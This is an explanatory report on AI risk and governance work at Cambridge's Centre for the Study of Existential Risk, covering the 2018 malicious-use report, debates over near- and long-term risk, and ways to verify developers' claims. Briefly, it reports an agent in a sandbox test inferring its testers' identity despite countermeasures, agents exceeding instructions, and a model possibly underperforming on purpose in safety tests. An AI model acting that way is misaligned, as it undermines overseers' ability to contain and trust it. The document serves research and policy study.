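# AI risk and governance research at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

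## What AI research does the centre do, and with whom?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge studies threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. It divides this work into biological risks, environmental risks, risks from artificial intelligence, and the general problem of managing extreme technological risk.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would not count as existential if the survivors rebuilt. The centre is less strict in practice. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research* page describes its remit as risks that "could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse", with no mention of recovery, and some of its AI work concerns much smaller harms, such as automated fraud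 and hacking.

CSER's sister centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), studies only AI but asks a wider range of questions about it, from discrimination by algorithms to machine consciousness. Both now belong to the Institute for Technology and Humanity. According to the institute's *About* page, the university launched it in November 2023 and put three centres in one place so that they would work together. The third, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, mostly develops AI systems.

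### Why AI is on the list

CSER's reasoning starts from the difference between narrow and general AI systems. A narrow system does one job. CSER's example is AlphaGo Zero, which became better than any human at the board game Go after playing against itself for three days, but could do nothing else. A general system would be able to learn and adapt across many domains. CSER thinks that if such systems came to outperform people in most domains, the change could be as large as the Industrial Revolution.

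The dangers then come from accidents, which CSER covers under "safety", and misuse, which it covers under "security". Engineers already struggle to make AI systems pursue the intended goals, and the same kind of mistake in a more powerful system would do more damage. A very capable AI is also an economic and military asset, so somebody may use it against other people, and groups competing to build it first may enter something like an arms race between states.

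CSER holds that nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, but that there is useful work to do anyway. A sceptic would object that research done years before a technology exists can easily address the wrong version of it. Stephen Cave, the director of the new institute, saw the same mismatch as a reason to do research. In the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* (2023), he warned that without research on where AI's abilities are heading, "we risk regulating redundant technology".

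Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a fully general system, meaning an AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. AI governance is the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, including both legislation and companies' internal rules.

CSER's page is several years old, and its remark that most AI systems are narrow is out of date. By December 2026 the best general-purpose models work as agents, planning and acting over many steps with little supervision. They write most of the code at the companies that build them, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. They also do research mathematics and have proved famous conjectures. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems remain imperfect and have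 not kept up with their abilities. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on running an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

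Readers of CSER's papers from 2018 to 2024 can therefore skim the passages on whether AI will ever become very capable. The claims about what companies, criminals and governments would do with such AI are still worth testing.

### AI: Futures and Responsibility

Most of CSER's AI work is done through AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a joint programme with CFI. It aims to understand which developments in AI might have extreme or long-lasting effects on society, find ways to steer those effects, and work with partners in government, industry and civil society to get the resulting policies adopted.

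Under the second aim, an intervention should be likely to do good across a range of possible futures. If forecasts of AI are unreliable, a measure that helps only under one forecast is a gamble. CSER researchers helped to write a 2020 report on how outsiders can check a developer's claims about its AI system. Such checks are useful whether AI progress is fast or slow.

The third aim is less usual for a university group. The researchers want particular things to happen, and the Trust & Technology Initiative, another Cambridge body, lists recommendations to UK, EU and UN bodies among the programme's work. Many of the papers are part analysis and part advocacy. That is no reason to distrust them, but it helps to notice which parts are which.

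The programme's research has also narrowed. Around 2020 its members were writing about AI in the response to Covid-19, which research communities drive progress on AI benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks), and early warning signs of transformative progress. The work is now "heavily focused" on powerful general-purpose AI and the organisations developing it, according to AI:FAR's *Research themes* page. On its *Safety, security and risk* page, the programme describes catastrophic risks from systems that grow more general, act more independently and plan over longer periods as companies pursue AGI. The same page mentions a collaboration with Kinds of Intelligence, a CFI project, on what tests of AI systems can and cannot reveal about risk.

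Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directs AI:FAR. He has a doctorate in genome evolution and used to be CSER's executive director. According to his Centre for Science and Policy profile, he works on foresight and on the governance and geopolitics of frontier AI, and leads several projects with research leaders in China and elsewhere.

It is harder to say where some of his best-known colleagues work in 2026:

- Shahar Avin was co-lead author of the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and of the 2020 report on checking developers' claims. In May 2024 CSER announced that he would join the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) on secondment, to lead a grant programme. The University of Cambridge's *Shahar Avin* profile gives his post as senior research associate at CSER, but it carries no date and is weak evidence of where he is now.
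- Haydn Belfield worked at CSER on the security implications of AI and co-wrote a 2024 paper on computing power as a tool of governance. The University of Cambridge's *Haydn Belfield* profile credits him with six years at the centre. He was already there in February 2018, so the text probably dates from 2024 at the latest and is no guide to his present job.
- Jess Whittlestone, once AI:FAR's deputy director, left Cambridge for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone* profile has her as its head of AI policy.
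- John Burden, who writes on how to evaluate AI systems, appears as a senior research associate in the Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* directory. That directory was online in August 2026, though it still listed Belfield too.

### A workshop, then a report

Several of the group's best-known publications are long reports with dozens of authors from companies, universities and think tanks. One of them, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), describes in an appendix how it was produced.

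It began with a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017 called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Avin chaired it with Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed. The workshop followed Chatham House rules, which let participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and participants then split into groups to think of attacks and then defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which defences looked useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft, sent it to all the participants and to other experts, and published the final version a year after the workshop. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 26 authors from 14 institutions.

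The paper examines what attackers could do with AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. Much of it concerns how AI reduces the labour an attack requires. In spear phishing, for example, an attacker writes to a chosen victim while posing as a friend or colleague. This works better than mass spam, but somebody has to pick the target, study the target's contacts and write a believable message, so attackers had to choose between reaching many people badly and reaching a few people well. An AI system that does the research and writing removes most of that trade-off, because each message takes little extra work once the system exists and any number of copies can run at once. More people can then carry out the attack and repeat it more often, including against victims who used to be too much trouble and victims whose language they don't speak.

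Other attacks would be new. Nobody can steer every drone in a large swarm by hand, and few people can imitate a stranger's voice, but software might do both. AI systems also have their own weaknesses. Changing a few pixels in the image of a stop sign might make a self-driving car misidentify it, even if the change is invisible or meaningless to a human driver.

Brundage and colleagues grouped the threats into digital, physical and political security and illustrated them with short fictional scenarios. In one, a cleaning robot joins identical robots at a Berlin ministry and sweeps corridors with them, then explodes when it recognises the finance minister's face. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where someone had bought it with cash.

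The authors did not conclude that attackers would win, because defences scale as well (a spam filter protects millions of people cheaply) and plenty of easy work remained in securing AI systems. They worried more about who would get the protection. Governments and large firms would buy it early, while small businesses, poorer states and private individuals would depend on whatever the big technology companies chose to build into their products. They also thought people would be harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking.

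The four main recommendations are rather mild. It is hard to imagine anyone objecting to them, but also hard to say what would count as following them. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should take seriously that their work is dual-use, meaning that it can be used for harm as well as good. The field should borrow methods from disciplines with more experience of that problem, above all computer security, where red teams deliberately try to find faults or possible misuses before others do. Finally, more kinds of people should join the discussion.

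The report's more interesting ideas are among its open questions. One was "central access", in which customers use an AI system as an online service without having a copy of it, so that the provider can watch for abuse. Companies now sell most of their strongest models this way, although commercial motives would explain that even if the report had no influence.

The report's warning about hacking has held up well. In 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model and found significant improvement on simulated cyberattacks that take many steps. This came after the five years the report covered, but within the five to ten years that Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned in *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the report. However, a simulation measures what a model can do and doesn't show that criminals are doing it. The report's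 story about an exploding robot has matched events less well, but the report said that its stories were not forecasts and that much of robotics was moving more slowly than the rest of the field.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* did not cover mass unemployment or dangers arising from interactions between parties who mean no harm, such as developers who cut corners on safety to stay ahead of each other. It described these threats as real and urgent but left them for further study. Competition between developers later became one of the main subjects of research at Cambridge.

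### Whose work is it?

The 2018 report was a collaboration between several institutions. Four of its 26 authors listed CSER as their affiliation: Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Belfield and the philosopher Simon Beard. Seven came from the Future of Humanity Institute and three from OpenAI. The report lists its authors in order of contribution, with Avin second and the other three from CSER sixteenth to eighteenth.

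CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) are even harder to separate. Ó hÉigeartaigh listed both affiliations on the 2018 report, but his University of Cambridge profile, *Sean O'hEigeartaigh*, lists only CFI as his department. Belfield's profile on the same site describes a job at CSER and also lists him under CFI. CFI includes AI:FAR among its own research programmes, so the several papers by these researchers that give only a CFI address may still have come from the joint programme.

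CSER's own list of AI publications, by contrast, is too broad. It includes *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), where Avin is thirteenth of 21 authors. It also includes a paper on the history and philosophy of a telescope collaboration, presumably because one of its many authors worked at the centre.

Authors' affiliations matter for more than credit. Employees of AI developers know things that academics can't easily find out, such as how a company trains and tests its models, so a report on AI risks is better informed when they help write it. But their employer has an interest in what the report recommends. Three of the people who advised governments in 2018 on the misuse of AI worked for OpenAI. Two of them, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, went on to co-found Anthropic, whose model the British government was testing for hacking ability in 2026.

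## Should present harms and catastrophic risks from AI be studied together?

Researchers disagree about which AI risks to address first. Some study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, while others study catastrophes that more advanced systems might cause. CSER's remit places it in the second group, but several people at Cambridge have argued that dividing the field this way is a mistake.

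### Presentists and futurists

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, named the two groups in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). "Presentists" want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, while "futurists" want it to go to AI that might one day transform the world. Some people hold both views.

Many futurists start from the general moral principle that all lives count equally, including future ones. Since far more people could live in the future than are alive now, they conclude that anything that might end civilisation matters a great deal, even if it is unlikely and a century away. Presentists start from existing AI systems and distrust speculation about hypothetical ones. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford,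 then at Microsoft, called such fears "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

One of Crawford's examples was software that assesses criminals in the United States and leads to harsher sentences for African-Americans. Baum noted that the principle that everyone counts equally is a reason to object to the software, but also the futurist's reason to disregard it, because the bias may have little effect on the distant future. This argument understandably makes people angry.

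Baum proposed replacing the division between presentists and futurists with one between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists who care about society could then work together to persuade everyone else. That might help with computer scientists who are indifferent to AI's social effects, but it does less to resolve the dispute between presentists and futurists, who already agree that these effects matter and disagree about which ones.

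### How the two sets of issues connect

A year later, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) made the Cambridge case in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the time, and CSER describes the paper as an invited contribution to a new journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that each group has reasons to take the other's work seriously. Futurists should care about the short term because the research directions, policies and collaborations that people develop now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. For example, a regulator that started by checking hiring software for bias would already have inspectors, legal powers and some experience of dealing with deception if more dangerous systems arrived later. Similarly, a field that spends ten years learning to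 explain the decisions of simple systems may be better able to explain those of complicated ones.

Presentists could in turn use the futurists' forecasts and contingency planning. For example, someone drafting a privacy law would benefit from a forecast of what surveillance software will be able to do by the time the law takes effect.

These are good reasons for the two groups to read each other's papers, but weaker reasons for dividing effort in any particular way, because connected problems can still compete for the same researcher's time.

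*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the stronger claim that AI systems already in use or coming soon could make an existential catastrophe more likely without being the catastrophe themselves. For example, disinformation probably won't kill everyone, but it may leave a country unable to agree on basic facts and therefore worse at handling a pandemic or a nuclear crisis. If this is right, some work on present harms is already work on existential risk. The paper proposes such mechanisms but leaves estimates of their likelihood to future research, so nobody knows yet whether the effect is large or negligible.

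### Four questions instead of two labels

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jess Whittlestone, then at CFI, criticized the labels "near-term" and "long-term".

They complain that "long-term" can mean that a problem will arise far in the future, that it involves much more capable AI, or that its consequences will last. People switch between these meanings, sometimes within a single definition. Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by date, as the ones society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. A crude algorithm in use today that entrenches inequality for generations fits neither category properly, so researchers may neglect it.

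The labels also make people misread each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argues that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni tried to rebut him by citing a survey suggesting that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in a reply that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem now. A survey about dates can't settle that, because if superhuman AI were fifty years away and making it safe took sixty, the work would already be late.

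Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the two labels with four dimensions:

- **Capabilities:** does the issue involve current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** are the effects on society immediate, or do they reach far into the future?
- **Certainty:** how well do people understand the issue, and how much of it is speculation?
- **Extremity:** how large could the effects be?

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are each a scale with many intermediate positions. The first two are things that "near" and "long" might refer to. Certainty and extremity relate more to why someone picks a topic, and they conflict because there is usually little evidence about the most extreme outcomes. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension causes much of the split.

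Here is how three issues might come out. The placements are rough, and people who study these issues would dispute some of them.

| | Biased hiring tool | Election disinformation | Loss of control of an advanced agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing systems, even simple ones | Existing systems, though better ones make it cheaper | Mostly beyond today's systems |
| Impacts | Immediate for the applicant, longer if inequality hardens | From one election to decades of distrust | Possibly permanent |
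| Certainty | High, since auditors can measure the bias | Mixed: fakes are easy to find, but their effect on votes is hard to measure | Low |
| Extremity | Serious for individuals, moderate for society | High if it changes who governs | Up to human extinction |

The old labels would group the hiring tool and the disinformation together as near-term and leave the agent by itself. On the four dimensions, disinformation falls between the other two. The hiring tool's position can also change depending on how many employers use it. A prejudiced manager affects one firm, but if a thousand employers buy the same tool, it can shut the same person out of all of them.

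Two people might agree on every cell of the table and still disagree about whether to put the hiring tool or the agent first. They would differ on how much certainty to give up for extremity, and a better forecast of AI progress wouldn't necessarily resolve their disagreement.

Most of Prunkl and Whittlestone's own work was on the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI, which they thought others had neglected. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* defends a similar choice with the Collingridge dilemma, which says that it is hard to predict a technology's effects before people develop it and often too late to change them afterwards. It recommends looking five to fifteen years ahead, where current trends still offer some guidance and the effects are not yet entrenched.

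### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) asked whether the groups focused on present harms and on catastrophic risks could get laws passed without resolving their disagreement. The paper is only partly Cambridge work, because Charlotte Stix was at Eindhoven University of Technology and Matthijs Maas did most of the writing on a University of Copenhagen grant before joining CSER.

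Their proposal borrows the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people set aside a theoretical dispute and agree on what to do, which makes sense when the dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Stix and Maas worried that policymakers would treat a quarrelling field as a set of interest groups. They point to nanotechnology in the early 2000s, when a public feud turned the field into a caricature and, they argue, reduced its influence on policy. By contrast, biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on standards for work with recombinant DNA, and a fairly united group of scientists helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missile systems. Three hand-picked cases don't prove much, and the superpowers had their own reasons to sign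 a treaty. Still, ministers plausibly listen more to experts who agree on what they want.

Stix and Maas name four areas where an agreement might work: how researchers publish work that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protecting people from systems that secretly shape their behaviour. Presentists and futurists can support the same bill against disinformation, the former to stop campaigns from deceiving voters this year and the latter to keep society able to recognise a coming catastrophe. Both also have reason to restrict systems that secretly shape behaviour, since presentists object to companies profiling and nudging people, and futurists fear that a government could use such tools to fix its values in place indefinitely.

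Stix and Maas warn that because the parties never discuss their reasons, they may not know when the agreement will stop holding. A quick deal on one policy can also cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to a better one. And the agreement may be reduced to a statement like "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which nobody opposes or can enforce. They call that a worst-of-both-worlds outcome and advise sticking to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

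People concerned with present harms and people concerned with catastrophic risks could agree that AI needs testing but disagree about which systems a law should cover. For those worried about losing control of AI, the largest models are the obvious place to start, but a harmful system such as a biased hiring tool can be tiny. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, arguing among other things that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that could prove just as disruptive.

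### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many presentists would reject cooperation altogether, because they think attention to catastrophe does damage. This objection grew much louder in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms are "real and present" and come from what people and companies do with automated systems. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

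*Nature* followed with an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Huw Price, a former academic director of both CSER and CFI, replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) by asking why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. This is hard to fault as a point about what to care about, but a regulator with twenty staff still has to decide how to divide their time between the two.

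Some critics accept that present harms and catastrophic risks are connected, but don't think existential risk needs to be a global priority. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that work on tangible, pressing problems can also reduce existential risk. So the connection doesn't by itself justify a centre for studying existential risk.

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, makes the most careful version of the objection. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) grant that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory inform each other. They think this fails in practice when longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, multiply the probability of a harm by its size. Even a 1% chance of losing all future generations then outweighs any harm to people alive now.

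This argument works against one kind of longtermism, but not against everyone who worries about extinction. Even without counting future generations, a 1% chance of killing eight billion living people is 80 million expected deaths. Loi and colleagues make a better point when they question the 1%. Nobody has observed a series of civilisations building advanced AI and counted the failures, so the figure is a personal judgment, however expert the person. They also suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy and leave societies unable to cooperate against existential threats. This is very close to the risk-factor argument, though it comes from the other side of the debate.

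Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether people actually get distracted in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments on 10,800 people between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely and serious various outcomes were.

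Headlines about existential risk from AI made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all groups in the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

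One result suggested distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so one result this close to significance is not surprising.

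In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that harms that affect people directly, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern about AI. They argue that extinction warnings have not mobilised the public for long. If so, futurists who want public support may need to draw on the presentists' work on present harms.

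These experiments provide limited evidence, because reading five headlines once is different from living through years of coverage, and the participants were not ministers or grant-makers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the Hoes and Gilardi result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves the question open for funding and regulation.

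Swoboda and colleagues looked at institutions and broke the objection that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into separate claims. Two of these were that such talk drives investment in AI and that it makes politicians legislate for the future. For each claimed effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether the talk had caused it and whether it had drawn attention from present harms. They found the claims largely unsupported. ChatGPT, for example, is a simpler explanation for both the investment in AI and the fear of it. They conceded that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. The group includes Prunkl and Risto Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, so it is not neutral, but its examples of politicians attending to present harms are real.

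The effect on funding is harder to judge. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, directed $336 million to AI safety research, but we can't tell from that figure whether the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination.

Published research shows no sign that either AI safety or AI ethics has absorbed the other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and found 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. Researchers mostly collaborated within their own field, with 83.1% of co-authorship links joining people in the same category. But about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. A single keyword from the other field is enough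 to count, so this may not mean much, though the fields are less separate than the co-authorship figure suggests.

### What agents change

When Ng made his remark about Mars, advanced AI was a topic for speculation. AI agents now cause real incidents by doing things that nobody authorised. If an agent broke into a medical database, it would violate the patients' privacy, which is the standard example of a near-term harm. The developer would also have failed to control the agent, which is the standard example of a long-term harm. Investigators would want the same logs whichever problem they were studying.

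On Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions, the capabilities involved in loss of control are now closer to those of existing systems, and people can be more certain that agents will exceed their instructions. The worst case is still as extreme and speculative as before, because an agent that breaks into a database is very different from one that nobody can stop. Stix and Maas had already asked whether failures in existing systems are small-scale versions of later, more dangerous ones, or whether that extrapolation is unwarranted. Incidents have made this question more pressing but have not answered it.

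Dates have therefore become a poor way to divide the field. The period that looked neglected in 2020, five to ten years ahead, is now the present. Some division of labour still makes sense, since a specialist in employment discrimination has no particular reason to study how to contain an agent. The case for joint work is strongest where both kinds of researcher need the same thing, most obviously access. Outside researchers depend on what the developer lets them see, whether they are looking for bias or for signs that a model evades control.

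## How can outsiders check what an AI developer says?

By 2019 more than 80 organisations had adopted ethics principles for AI, many of which made similar promises about safety, security, fairness and privacy. The principles are not binding, and it is often unclear what a company would have to do to follow them. People outside the company usually can't tell whether it is following them.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ten ways to improve on this. It came out in April 2020, a year after a workshop in San Francisco. Of its five lead authors, Avin and Belfield were at CSER, two were at OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang did part of the work at OpenAI. Ten of the 59 authors worked for OpenAI and three for CSER, so an AI company's own staff contributed much of this advice on checking up on AI companies.

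"Toward Trustworthy AI Development", a 2020 report, compares AI with air travel. Passengers trust planes because of standards, laws and institutions that the manufacturer doesn't control, rather than because the manufacturer advertises its commitment to safety. AI had very few such safeguards in 2020.

### What makes a claim verifiable

The report defines a verifiable claim as a statement that is precise enough to be false and whose likelihood of being true can be judged from evidence and arguments. A promise to follow published rules on data use is verifiable, since somebody could find a violation. "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests" is too vague to qualify, because almost any conduct is compatible with it.

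This is a much looser standard than formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has some property, given certain assumptions. Engineers use formal verification for software in safety-critical systems, but it works poorly on machine learning models, which are usually too large for existing techniques. Someone must also first define the desired property mathematically, and nobody knows how to do that for a property like not helping terrorists.

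Formal methods can still find faults in the ordinary code around a model. Researchers who ran such a tool on YOLO, a widely used program for recognising objects in images, found memory leaks and possible divisions by zero. Fixing these makes the program more reliable, but it doesn't show that the model will recognise a pedestrian. The authors settle for evidence short of proof on claims of that kind.

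### Audits, red teams, bounties and incident reports

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* sorts its ten mechanisms into institutions, software and hardware. The four institutional mechanisms affect who examines an AI system and what people gain by reporting its faults.

Developers have good reasons to protect trade secrets, personal data and systems that criminals could misuse, but secrecy can also hide a broken promise. An independent third-party auditor sees the confidential material and tells the public whether the developer's claims about it are accurate, as an accountant does with a company's books. The auditor might be a public agency with the power to punish, or a private firm. Under one scheme, a "regulatory market", the government decides how safe an industry must be and private bodies compete to design and run the checks. The report recommends only a task force to study how to conduct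 and fund audits. Nobody had established methods for auditing AI, and the authors didn't know who should pay or whether licensing auditors was feasible in such a varied field.

Red teaming can find risks that a developer misses, since the people who build a system are often bad at imagining how someone would abuse it. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommends that every organisation developing AI run these exercises and share its methods. It also suggests a professional community of red-teamers from many companies, which would give small firms access to skills they can't afford alone. However, companies may not want to show their systems to people from rival firms, and a community that shares one set of techniques may miss the same attacks everywhere, giving its members a false sense of security.

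Bounties offer a formal way to report faults, and a reward for looking for them, to outsiders who have neither. Software companies already pay "bug bounties", with larger sums for more serious faults, and the authors recommend that AI developers pilot the same for bias and safety problems. A programmer can usually repair a bug, but a biased model may have no ready fix. The authors would sometimes have developers pay anyway, because users benefit from knowing about the problem. There may also be too few people looking for faults for a lack of reports to be good evidence that a system has none.

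The last institutional mechanism is sharing incidents, meaning cases where an AI system did something unexpected that caused harm or could have. A company that publishes its own failures bears all of the embarrassment, even though its competitors also learn from them. The report recommends more sharing, and proposes that a neutral body collect the details under a confidentiality agreement, remove the company's name and put the case in a database. The Partnership on AI, a membership organisation of companies and non-profits, had started a database from public sources. The report acknowledges that sharing some incidents doesn't show that a company has shared them all.

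### Logs, explanations and private data

An audit trail is a traceable record of how people designed, trained, tested and ran a system. Aircraft carry flight recorders for this purpose, but AI had no equivalent standard, so investigators might be unable to reconstruct an accident. The 2020 report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommends that standards bodies write audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI and publish them free of charge. Whoever writes them will have to trade completeness against efficiency and resistance to tampering.

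Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces its outputs. One image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, which accuracy tests would not reveal if the wolves in the test pictures also stood in snow. The report recommends funding this research with auditors' needs in mind. It acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition of interpretability, and that it is hard to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. A clear but wrong explanation is dangerous because it gives people unwarranted confidence.

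Privacy-preserving machine learning trains or uses a model without exposing people's data. In federated learning, the data stays on each person's phone and only updates to the model leave it. Encrypted computation lets a model process data that its operator can't read. Differential privacy adds random noise, as in a survey where each person secretly flips a coin, answers honestly if it lands heads, and otherwise flips again and lets the second flip choose the answer. If a share *p* of people would honestly answer yes, the expected share of yes answers is *p*/2 + 1/4. When 40% say yes, the researcher can estimate that the true figure is 30%, but can't be sure that any particular person's yes was honest.

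The main obstacles were that few developers had the skills to use these techniques and that there was no standard way to compare them. The paper recommends shared, open-source tools with common measures of performance. Each technique requires more computing or reduces accuracy. Federated learning alone doesn't guarantee privacy, because a model can memorise some of its training data and later reveal it.

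### Secure chips and computing power

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that protects data even from an intruder who controls the rest of the machine. iPhones keep face recognition data in one. In 2020, enclaves were available on ordinary processors but not on the specialised chips that developers use for the largest models. The report recommends that industry and academia develop security features for these chips. Combined with remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software it is running, such features might one day prove that a model had never left a particular chip. Redesigning them for every generation of chips would be expensive, and researchers have broken the security of some existing enclaves.

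Compute measurement means working out how much computing power a project used. Companies had no standard way to do this in 2020, and a simple count of operations can mislead because an operation on 8-bit numbers needs less hardware than one on 64-bit numbers. With good figures, an auditor could notice that a company had far more computing power than its declared projects accounted for and ask about the rest. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) recommends that at least one laboratory account for a single project in great detail and report whether others could do the same. It does not call for compulsory reporting at that level, because it was unclear whether that would be worthwhile. Governments have since used compute for another purpose, to decide which models to regulate.

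The simplest of the ten proposals is for governments to fund substantially more computing power for university researchers. These researchers have no financial stake in a company's claims, but they often can't afford to reproduce a large model or test it thoroughly. The report acknowledges that this funding would compete with other public spending and could make universities dependent on a particular provider.

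### Checking one claim

A company could truthfully say that it tested a new model for dangerous misuse before release even if the only test was one employee asking the model three harmful questions on the morning of the launch.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) offer a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It is designed to let outsiders judge how rigorous the tests were, and it covers what the tests measured, how testers ran them and how the results affected the company's decisions. For example, a company might report that outside biologists spent three weeks in March testing a named version of its model, with the safety filters switched off, to see whether it helped untrained people plan the production of a dangerous pathogen. The company might add that the model scored below a limit set in February, and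 that it released the same version in April.

Engineers break down claims about the safety of nuclear plants and aircraft in a similar way. In their Claims, Arguments and Evidence framework, a main claim rests on smaller ones, and an explicit argument connects each smaller claim to its evidence. Here is how the framework might apply to the pathogen tests.

| Part of the claim | What would give evidence | Doubt that remains |
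|---|---|---|
| Outsiders tested the model in March | An audit trail with dated logs, which an auditor compares with the testers' own records | The company may have left out an earlier test that went badly |
| The tests could have found the danger | A skilled red team, and an auditor who repeats some of the tests | A better team might have succeeded, or the model might have underperformed on purpose |
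| The score was below a limit set beforehand | A dated record of the limit | The limit may have been too lax |
| The company released the version it tested | Remote attestation, or an auditor's comparison of the two versions | The company could change the filters or add new tools the next day |
| Nothing since has contradicted the result | Bounties, incident reports, and tests by academics with enough compute | Perhaps nobody looked, or nobody reported what they found |

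Interpretability might help with the second row if researchers could use it to tell a model that lacks an ability from one that has the ability but doesn't show it in tests. Encrypted computation could let an auditor test a sensitive model without receiving a copy from the company. Compute records might show that the company kept training the model after the tests.

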